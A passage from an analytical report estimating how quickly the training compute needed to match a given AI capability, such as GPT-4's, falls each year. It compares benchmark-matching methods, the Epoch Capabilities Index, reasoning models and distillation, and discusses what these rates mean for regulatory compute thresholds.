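| 15 or above | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 or above | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 or above | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 or above | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 or above | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
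| 40 or above | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 or above | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 or above | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 or above | August to September 2025 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 or above | August to September 2025 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median line falls 16× a year, halving every 2.9 months. Scher's other headline figure, a weighted mean of the slopes, is 57× a year, or a halving time of two months. He chose the weights by judgement and gave zero weight to the top three lines, which have only two models each.

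Most of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from two lines. Removing the line for 45 lowers the weighted mean to 25×, and also removing the line for 25 lowers it to 17×. The line for 45 fell about 330-fold in less than seven months, which is equivalent to 30,000-fold over a year. Such a rapid fall is unlikely to last a year, so the median is the safer summary.

Scher, who also takes earlier research into account, believes the compute needed falls about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He previously believed the rate was 3×, but now thinks he should have known better because that figure left out post-training.

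### The line for GPT-4's score

GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, so the line for 20 or above is the relevant one for a threshold tied to GPT-4. That line also has more models than any other and covers 28 months. The lines for 5, 10 and 15 start with GPT-4 too, but only because the data contain no weaker early model with a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from late 2022, scores 8.3, but no figure is available for its training compute, so the line for 5 starts with a model that scores far above 5.

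Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on the number of chips and the length of the run. From March 2023 to July 2025 is 2.33 years, so at 8.6× a year:

8.6^2.33 ≈ 150, and 2.1×10^25 / 150 ≈ 1.4×10^23 FLOP

At the 3× a year from the scaling-law fit, the result is more than ten times higher:

3^2.33 ≈ 13, and 2.1×10^25 / 13 ≈ 1.6×10^24 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's price, the first run would cost about $100,000 and the second about $1.1 million, compared with about $15 million for GPT-4.

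The figure of 1.4×10^23 comes from a fitted trend line, which need not pass exactly through GPT-4 or any later model. A model can also count with a score of 20, slightly below GPT-4's. Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-4's compute "low-precision". If that estimate were too high or too low by a factor of three, a line joining the trend's two ends would give a yearly rate anywhere from about 5× to 14×.

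Scher also ran the analysis with only the "Confident" estimates, which excludes GPT-4. The trend line for scores of 20 or above then starts in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, nearly twice GPT-4's compute. The estimated compute needed to reach that score falls by 40× a year instead of 8.6×, even though the threshold is the same and the later models are largely unchanged.

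The rate for GPT-4's score is the lowest among the nine lines that Scher weighted. All the lines for higher scores cover a year or less. Catching up with stronger models may really be quicker, and Erdil and Besiroglu found something similar for image classifiers. But short lines are also noisier, and most of these cover 2025, when many developers were adopting reasoning for the first time. There is too little data to separate these explanations. The 8.6× line is the better estimate for GPT-4, and the 57× average provides very little information about it.

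### How far one model can move a line

In the published discussion of Scher's analysis, a commenter argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the results. The commenter thought both developers had used a huge amount of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any competent follower would seem to make rapid progress. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band with an estimated 3.4×10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. Scher agrees that methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

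He reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result, but noted that the drop in the mean was large for two data points.

Scher accepted a related criticism. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, but it is missing from the data because it has no reliable compute estimate. If it were included, Grok 3 would not have set the starting point, and the line would be less steep. The commenter suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with developers who use compute efficiently and another for catching up with those who don't. A regulator would need the rate that matches how efficiently the reference model was trained.

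To test how much the estimates depend on single models, Scher removed each record-holder in turn, let other models take its place, and fitted the line again. For scores of 20 or above, the estimates ranged from 7.8× to 33× a year. For scores of 10 or above, where the line is fitted to three models, they ranged from 1.2× to about ten million× a year. He concludes that outliers are not the main reason for the high rates, since most lines stay steep whichever model he removes. This reasonably supports the claim that progress is well above 3× a year, but it doesn't support any particular rate.

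Errors in the compute estimates tend to make the compute needed to reach a capability look too low. A model whose compute is overestimated usually drops out because another model appears to have used less, while a model whose compute is underestimated sets the record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong entries for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He found the errors only by checking the models that most affected the trend lines.

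When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose ten models all used the same compute and their estimates were off by that much, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The lowest estimate would typically be between a fifth and a quarter of the true figure. Since more models compete for the record in later years than in 2023, this underestimate grows over time and makes the line steeper. The real bias is probably smaller, because estimates are much better when developers publish a model's parameter count and training tokens. It is also circular to use estimates inferred from scores to measure how much compute a score requires.

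Some of the scores are estimates too. Artificial Analysis marks these, mostly for older models, as provisional until it has tested the models itself, and it does not explain how it estimates them. One critic thought this could distort the early part of every line. Scher repeated the analysis with models from July 2024 onwards, most of which the company had tested, and got a median of 17× and a weighted mean of 71×. This rerun excludes GPT-4, so it addresses the objection only for the overall rate.

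The compute figures mostly omit post-training. Scher believes it added less than 10% for the great majority of these models, with Grok 4 as an exception. An omission of that size hardly matters for the GPT-4 line. Even if post-training had doubled the compute of the line's latest models and added nothing to GPT-4's, the rate would fall only from 8.6× to 6.4× a year. The omission is more serious for newer models. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made V3.2-Exp by training five specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. A pre-training total leaves out the specialists' extra training.

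Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts the whole approach for these reasons. Epoch AI notes that lines fitted to a handful of points sometimes give absurd results, such as 30,000× a year, and that discarding those as outliers somewhat undermines trust in the rest. The same method gives a median of about 10× on Epoch AI's own index. Scher replies that he does not trust any single number either, but that nearly all of the lines are steeper than he had expected. By the end of their exchange, Scher's main critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress when post-training is included.

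### Tests that came after GPT-4

Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability. When test questions appear in the training text, often with their answers, a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. This is called contamination. Developers also commonly and deliberately train models on problems that resemble a test. This teaches a real skill, but the skill may be narrower than readers would infer from the score.

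Training on a benchmark's questions, or on the kinds of task it tests, makes progress look faster when models are matched by benchmark score, because developers of later models have had more opportunity to do both. AIME 2025, one of the ten tests in the index Scher used, is a mathematics contest held two years after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 cannot have been trained on its questions, but a model from the summer of 2025 could have been. Other tests in the index measure how well a model uses software tools over many steps, which hardly anyone trained models to do in early 2023.

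Scher acknowledges that this puts old models at a disadvantage, but he thinks it is often the right comparison. Someone who wants to know what it will take to match today's best model at next year's work should use next year's tests. He grants that this differs from asking how much compute is needed to reproduce what a model could do at release. A threshold tied to GPT-4 depends on that second question, which the index is poorly suited to answer.

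Scher's critic was puzzled that a version of EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion parameters was important to the line for 25 or above, one of the steepest. The line for 20 or above ends on the same day in July 2025, probably with the same model. If so, a model small enough to run on a phone counts in the data as at least the equal of GPT-4. It may well be better at contest mathematics, but it almost certainly has far less factual knowledge about the world, and a regulator worried about knowledge of biology or chemistry would not call the two equivalent.

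Nobody has measured how much contamination and benchmark training add to the rate. Scher's critic thought later models were more likely to have trained for the tests but that contamination was probably a minor factor. Epoch AI is only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates because of benchmark training, since some of what models learn from it transfers to other tasks. For the rate to be 3× a year instead of 8.6×, truly matching GPT-4 in July 2025 would have to take about 12 times as much compute as the GPT-4 line implies. Benchmark training alone could explain that gap only if it were very widespread. A threefold correction seems more plausible and would lower the rate to about 5.4× a year.

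Private tests would help. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 657 business tasks that developers cannot see and that are now part of the index. A regulator could keep a similar set and run both the reference model and the later models compared with it on those tasks. Running these tests would require continued access to GPT-4, whose parameters OpenAI has never published.

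### Less training and longer answers

Reasoning models would complicate the comparison even with better tests, because their longer answers replace some training compute with inference compute. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, but GPT-4 had no reasoning setting.

He examined one pair of models closely. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months later. The older model uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token, while the newer one has 30 billion and uses about 3 billion at a time. Scher calculated the training compute of each from its parameters and tokens and added 10% for post-training:

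| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6×10^24 FLOP | 7.8×10^23 FLOP |
| Tokens written to complete the index | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
| Cost of those tokens | $3.40 | $38 to $151, depending on the provider |

The newer model did better on the tests with an eleventh of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to 47× a year. But it generated seven times as many tokens, and even at the lower price it cost users 11 times as much to run.

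Prices are a poor guide to the computation, though. At two operations per active parameter for each token, Qwen2.5 used about 1.2×10^18 operations to complete the index, while Qwen3 used about 3.6×10^17, roughly a third as many, despite its longer answers. (These figures leave out the extra work of attending to long passages, which would raise Qwen3's somewhat.) Scher also expects Qwen3 to cost providers less per token. The two base models, before any reasoning training, were close in ability when he compared them on a different set of tests. Most of the elevenfold saving in training compute therefore seems to be real for this pair. But it is only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were near the record for efficiency.

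Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a broader estimate. Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not reason at length. They used the usual relationship between pre-training compute and test scores to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two mathematics tests, the improvement from early reasoning models was about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would give.

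Applying the full tenfold correction to the GPT-4 line would raise the July 2025 figure from 1.4×10^23 to 1.4×10^24 FLOP and lower the rate to 3.2× a year, almost exactly the rate from the scaling-law fit. That correction is probably too large, because Ho and Berg suggest that about half of the benefit comes from the training itself and remains when the model answers directly. If each half is worth a factor of about three, removing only the half that depends on longer answers gives a rate of about 5× a year.

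Whether to make the correction depends on what the threshold is meant to prevent. Scher leaves inference out because it is usually cheap compared with the harm. He cites research in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. An attacker who can pay that will not be deterred if the price doubles, so what matters is whether the model can do the job at all. His critic answered that current models are far from catastrophic abilities, and that running cost matters a great deal for ordinary paid work. Scher's argument is stronger for a regulator concerned with a few dangerous acts than for one concerned with thousands of copies running at once, because at that scale the cost of inference limits what a developer can do.

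Prices offer an independent check on how much cheaper a fixed capability has become. Scher found that the lowest price per token for models that score 20 or above fell 20× a year between March 2023 and August 2025, which looks as steep as the fall in his training results. But price per token doesn't account for the growing number of tokens in each answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to calculate the price of completing a whole benchmark, and found that the price of a fixed score fell 5× to 10× a year.

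Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with downloadable weights, which many companies can host, and divided out a fall in hardware prices of about 1.3× a year. This left a fall of about 3× a year. For the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Tadepalli gives their result as 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×, and notes that the rate depends strongly on the score chosen.

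Scher treats these prices as a small reason to lower his estimate. A developer who matches an old model by training a smaller one usually saves on inference too, so a 16-fold yearly fall in training compute should also somewhat lower the cost of running models. The two rates need not match exactly, because longer answers use up part of the saving, and a developer can cut training compute by training on better text without making the model smaller. Still, a 57-fold yearly fall in training compute is hard to reconcile with a yearly fall of about 3-fold in the cost of running models.

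### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher also published a forecast of how far the required training compute would fall in a year. He started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which had an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training compute and, by his data, an index score of 65.9. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest training compute of any model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24. The critic who had objected to Llama and Grok predicted 3×10^23 FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold, with an interval from 6×10^22 to 10^24.

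As Scher remarked, his forecast and the critic's are closer than their argument suggests. The critic's forecast was also riskier. If the compute needed fell 3× a year, the model trained with the least compute would use 1.3×10^24 FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval but outside the critic's.

The date has passed, but the current index can't show whether the target was reached, because the tests and weights behind a score of 65 have changed. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped three of the old tests, including AIME 2025. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed another test because the best models had nearly mastered it, replaced three with harder successors, and changed the weights. Scores fell sharply although the models had not changed. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* lists that model at 32.9, and LLMBase lists it at 25.4, both using data from Artificial Analysis.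 After the June change, the best model of any kind scored 60, so no model had reached the target if it is read literally.

Artificial Analysis replaced two more tests in version 4.3, and a form of that version was still in use in late October. Version 5 followed, with nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may differ because of the tests and not the models. Only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5 score at the start of November. The blogger datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that a single version change moved the published scores by about 30% on average.

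A judge could go back to the original ten tests, since Artificial Analysis keeps copies of its evaluation datasets and anyone can run models with downloadable weights. The expense would be small. According to Aigazine, running the old index on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model cost $53.

The judge would first have to settle which target applies. LLMBase still lists ten results for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, including all three tests that version 4.0 dropped. Their unweighted average is 57.1, nearly nine points below the 65.9 in the forecast. Scher may have used the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model with almost the same name. If so, "a score of 65" and "as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp" are different targets, and the first is much harder to reach with little compute.

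No public model clearly meets either central forecast. MiMo-V2-Flash scored high enough, with 66 on the old index in December 2025. But Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash* lists 15 billion active parameters, so 1.9×10^23 FLOP would be enough to train it on only 2.1 trillion tokens, and 3×10^23 FLOP on 3.3 trillion. Recent models of this kind train on far more text; gpt-oss-20b used about 14 trillion tokens.

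Small models can take a lot of compute to train for the same reason. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index as it then stood, within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. If it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, Scher's figure of 1.9×10^23 FLOP is enough to train it on only 1.2 trillion tokens.

The more likely candidates have around 3 billion active parameters and could be trained on ten trillion tokens without exceeding Scher's figure. Cohere's North Mini Code is that size. It scored 27.6 in June 2026, apparently on the version of the index on which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 32.9, though Cohere built it mainly for programming. Several other models of this size would need to be tested before anyone could call the forecasts wrong.

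A judge could instead restate the target on a fixed scale. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparing models released years apart, and Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144 on Epoch AI's own index. Either index would allow a fair comparison over time, but each weights abilities differently from the ten tests that Scher and his critic had in mind, so the judge would be measuring something slightly different from what they forecast.

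## A common capability scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

GPT-4 and the best models of 2026 have few useful tests in common. A benchmark saturates when most models score close to 100%. It then can't separate strong models from stronger ones, and its replacement is usually too hard for older models. For example, WinoGrande, a test of common sense, can't distinguish OpenAI's o1 from its successor o3, and GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Replacing old tests with new ones, as Artificial Analysis does, means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

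The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Anson Ho and four co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They also used it to produce a central estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year.

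### Linking models through shared tests

The method gives every model a capability, C, and every test a difficulty, D, and relates them to the model's score:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is the test's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a 2023 model has a score only on an old test, a 2026 model only on a new one, and a 2024 model on both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

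| | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| 2024 model | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| 2026 model | not taken | 88% | 4 |

A model that scores 88% on a test is two units above the test's difficulty, so the 2024 model is at 2. The 2024 model gets half of the new test right, so the new test's difficulty is also 2, and the 2026 model, two units higher, must be at 4. By the formula, the 2026 model would score 98% on the old test, and the 2023 model would score 12% on the new one.

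The slopes and difficulties are not known in advance, so Ho's team estimated them together with the capabilities, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and the fit does not use release dates or compute. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

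The public index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper therefore equals about 24 index points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The nine-point width of that interval corresponds to about a tenfold difference in training compute, based on the paper's estimate of how much compute raises capability.

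A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models score higher than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. A regulator worried about one danger could use a narrower scale, and Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

To look for signs that developers train for particular tests, Ho's team compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with capabilities estimated from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates only 0.12 units higher, which could easily be chance, but a difference of that size corresponds to a factor of two in compute. The comparison averages over models, so it can't show whether the effect has grown since GPT-4.

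### From capability to compute

To get from capability to compute, Ho's team assumed a straight-line relationship:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute and k is the capability gained each time compute rises 2.7-fold. Everything else that makes a model better goes into b, which they read as the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises from b1 to b2, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Setting k × ln(F1) + b1 equal to k × ln(F2) + b2 gives the saving:

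F1 / F2 = e^((b2 − b1) / k)

The estimate of k comes from model families, each trained by one developer in the same way at different sizes, so that compute was the main difference within a family. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the other models with compute estimates, b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier of capability. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

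The paper also tries several other approaches. The last column applies each central rate to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Approach | Fall per year | Range | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.8×10^23 FLOP |
| The same, with distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× | 4.0×10^23 FLOP |
| k from Llama families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3× to 40× | 1.2×10^23 FLOP |
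| k from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× | 1.4×10^24 FLOP |
| Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× | 2.5×10^22 FLOP |
| Direct matching | about 10× | 2× to 400× | 10^23 FLOP |

Ho's later list of estimates gives the first range as 2× to 50×. The 9× figure may be more relevant to a regulator than the 6×, because the compute needed to reproduce a capability depends on the most efficient developer at each date. The models with the highest b are the most efficient, regardless of size.

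The regression fits capability to compute and release date in one step, without using families. Like the scaling-law fit, it can't cleanly separate the effects of date and compute.

Direct matching resembles Scher's analysis but uses overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide, instead of minimum scores. The band from 1.4 to 1.7, which includes GPT-4, gives 10× a year, close to Scher's 8.6× for GPT-4's score. But the band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300× a year. Since moving the edges by 0.1 units can change the rate thirtyfold, the 10× for GPT-4's band could be right partly by luck.

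A simpler check uses the public index, where gpt-oss-20b scores 137, well above GPT-4. It took roughly 3×10^23 to 6×10^23 FLOP to train, 35 to 70 times less than GPT-4 used 29 months earlier. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by at least 4.4× to 5.9× a year. As in the comparison with GPT-3, some of that fall may come from training on stronger models' outputs and from reasoning at length.

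### Why leaving out distilled models changed little

Ho's team excluded distilled models from their main analysis because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute of its final training run, which doesn't include the teacher's compute. Including these models added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and lowered the average k slightly, to 0.1625. The yearly rate fell from 6× to 5×.

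That small change is weak evidence of how much compute distillation saves, because most distilled models are smaller and less capable versions of a leading model, and few of them would affect a trend measured at the frontier of capability. The separation is also imperfect, since developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho's team thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and many models that stayed in the data were probably also trained on synthetic text. The 6× figure is closer to the rate for independent reproduction than Scher's estimates are, but it still includes some help from other models.

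### How much depends on Llama

The whole estimate depends on k, which comes from twelve Llama models. Few other developers have published both the training compute and the test scores of several models built the same way. The paper counts four models in each family, although Meta released Llama 3.1 in only three sizes.

The three families give quite different answers:

| Family | k | Fall per year | 95% interval |
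|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A small change in k matters so much because it enters the calculation twice. If compute helps less, better software must explain more of the observed improvement, so b rises faster. Each unit of b is then also worth more compute. Combining the two steps gives:

yearly fall in compute needed = e^(g/k) / yearly growth in compute used

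Here g is the yearly rise in capability at the frontier. The paper's results imply that g was about 0.60 and that the compute used grew about 5.8-fold a year. With k = 0.168, e^(0.60/0.168) is about 36, and dividing by 5.8 gives about 6×.

Estimates of k can vary widely even within one model family, as they do for Llama 3.1. Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, so their compute differs in proportion to their parameters. From 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, compute rises almost ninefold and the public index rises 10.1 points. From 70 billion to 405 billion, compute rises almost sixfold but the index rises only 3.5 points. The smaller pair alone would imply a rate of about 4× a year, and the larger pair alone more than 200× a year. The index scores are uncertain by several points, so much of this difference may be noise. Ho's team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs from the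 other families, and they trust its estimate less.

Estimating k from every model with a compute estimate avoids relying on Meta and gives the narrowest interval. But it introduces a bias, which Ho's team point out. Later models have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the software gains to compute. That makes k too high, at 0.22, and the yearly rate too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an even higher slope from Epoch AI's work, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in compute. That is roughly 0.27 in the same units as k, and by the formula above it would imply a yearly rate of only about 1.6×.

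Frontier progress also sped up. Ho's team fitted two straight lines to frontier capability and found that it rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year after. If compute grew equally fast in both periods and k stayed at 0.168, the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.4 a year before that date and 10 a year after it. The public index shows a similar change. Frontier models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, while the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning therefore probably accounts for much of the 6×, and some of that gain depends on longer answers rather than on training that needs less compute.

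### Developers with better methods

Whitfill's objection to the scaling-law fit, that a developer's choice of compute may depend on how good its methods are, applies to almost any estimate from published models. In his simulation, the true rate of progress in using data was 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when developers with better methods tended to use more text (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

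Whitfill's suggestion that progress might be nine times slower comes from comparing two exponents for the effect of more training text on loss. Controlled experiments, in which the methods stay fixed, give about 0.37, while the scaling-law fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is the effect of a later date divided by the effect of more text, so if the fit understated the effect of text ninefold, it overstated progress ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and his 2024 co-authors had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data.

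There is little reason to apply the factor of nine to the index, where it would turn 6× a year into 6^(1/9), or about 1.2×. Comparing models within a family is already close to the controlled experiment that Whitfill recommends. Meta used nearly the same methods for each model in a Llama family, so differences between developers can't distort k. They can still distort the trend in b, because different developers held the frontier at different times. The regression has no such protection against differences between developers, which is a further reason to doubt its 20×.

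Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how efficiently different developers use training compute. They fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times as efficient. Microsoft's advantage probably comes partly from its small Phi models, which it trained partly on synthetic data. Efficiency also varied widely among models from a single developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

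Whitfill was right that developers differ, but after allowing for those differences, Mertens and colleagues still found that the compute needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the fall is roughly 3.4× a year. Their method assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant, so it doesn't fully remove the bias. Developers of larger models also tended to use compute less efficiently, which would make estimates like the scaling-law fit too high, but this pattern was too weak to be statistically reliable.

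For a regulator, differences between developers also matter. A threshold has to cover the developer who can reach the reference capability with the least compute, and Mertens and colleagues' average is a poor guide to how much that developer needs. The least compute used to reach a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over about two years among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

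### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead measures capability by METR's time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Unlike loss, it captures gains from post-training, and it relates more directly to useful work.

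Their calculation has the same form as the index formula. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated that a 1% rise in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and compute alone would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that growth. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves roughly 3.5× a year for better software. Their 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×. Ho's list gives rounded values of 3× for the estimate and 2× to 40× for the range.

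This is much lower than the 20× estimated from Llama 3.1 on the capability index, but the two studies found nearly the same effect of compute. Ho's team found that one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69. Their k of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 therefore means that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.44%, almost exactly Whitfill and colleagues' figure. The estimates differ mainly in how fast models improved. Whitfill and colleagues' data go back to 2019, while the index estimate starts in 2023 and gives more weight to the rapid gains from reasoning models.

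The 3.5× figure is weaker support for the older 3× figure than it seems, because it averages over a slower period and its slope comes from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks and tested the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

### Ho's best guess

In February 2026 Ho's own overall estimate was that the compute needed falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. After two years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 10^23 FLOP at the central rate, 2.5×10^24 at the slowest rate in the interval, and 4×10^21 at the fastest.

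Ho's figure is a judgement, given without a calculation. Writing for Epoch AI, he describes the evidence as poor and says his answer might change from day to day. His main reason for believing that the compute needed falls several-fold a year is that different methods, with different faults, are all consistent with such a fall. He also cites the earlier results for image classifiers, figures from AI companies, and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

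The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the estimates use the same models and the same compute database, and Ho co-wrote two of the four studies of pre-training on his list. The estimates could therefore all be wrong in the same direction.

Ho's case for going above 3× is stronger. His figure covers all training compute, including post-training, while the scaling-law fit covered only pre-training. By one estimate he lists, individual post-training improvements have often been worth 5× to 30×. Early reasoning models gained about 10× on some benchmarks. Anthropic has informally put the yearly gain from post-training at 3×, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3× for pre-training would give about 9× a year. Ho doesn't make this calculation, and it would count some gains twice if better data improved both stages. But it does show that his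 10× is compatible with the older 3×, which leaves out post-training.

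## Distilled models with the teacher's compute counted

Many of the small models that now match GPT-4 were probably distilled in part from larger ones, but their published compute figures exclude the larger models' compute. By the usual count, training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes 4.8×10^22 FLOP. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher generated those tokens and the count includes the teacher's training, the total is about 770 times higher. Neither figure estimates the compute a developer without a teacher would need to match the student's capability.

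### What a student gets from a teacher

In ordinary training, a language model adjusts its parameters at each position in a text to make the actual next token more likely. If p_S is the probability that the student gives to a token, the loss at that position is:

ordinary loss = −log p_S(actual token)

In the original form of distillation, the student tries to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible token. With p_T for the teacher's probabilities, the loss becomes:

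distillation loss = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a), summed over all tokens a

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. For a sentence about the beginning of something beautiful, BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to "future", "story" and "world". The text itself contains only one of these words, but the teacher's probabilities show that all five fit and roughly how well. A student trained on these probabilities gets more information from each token, so it may need fewer tokens.

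Researchers disagree about why distillation works. One theory is that any softening of the targets helps, because it keeps the student from becoming overconfident. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs. With a tenth of the data, ordinary training reached 35.4% accuracy. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong labels added 0.4 points, while using a teacher's probabilities added 25.5. With all the data, the teacher added only 2.1 points. The teacher therefore helped mainly through what it had learned, and it helped most when the student had much less data than the teacher had.

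In the second method, the teacher writes text and the student is trained on it with the ordinary loss. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so this works through a paid chat service, and the same text can train any number of students. Microsoft's small Phi models, a well-known example, were trained partly on textbook-style material written by larger models. That may explain part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage in Mertens and colleagues' comparison, because the usual compute figures leave out the compute used by the models that wrote the text.

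DistilBERT, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2019, is an early example of the first method. It has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. The gap was larger on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3.

DistilBERT trained for about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours. Sanh and colleagues compare this with the 24,576 chip-hours used for RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative of BERT. DistilBERT used about 3% of RoBERTa's chip-hours, but its 97% performance figure is relative to BERT, so the two figures aren't evidence that a developer could get 97% of a model's performance with 3% of its compute.

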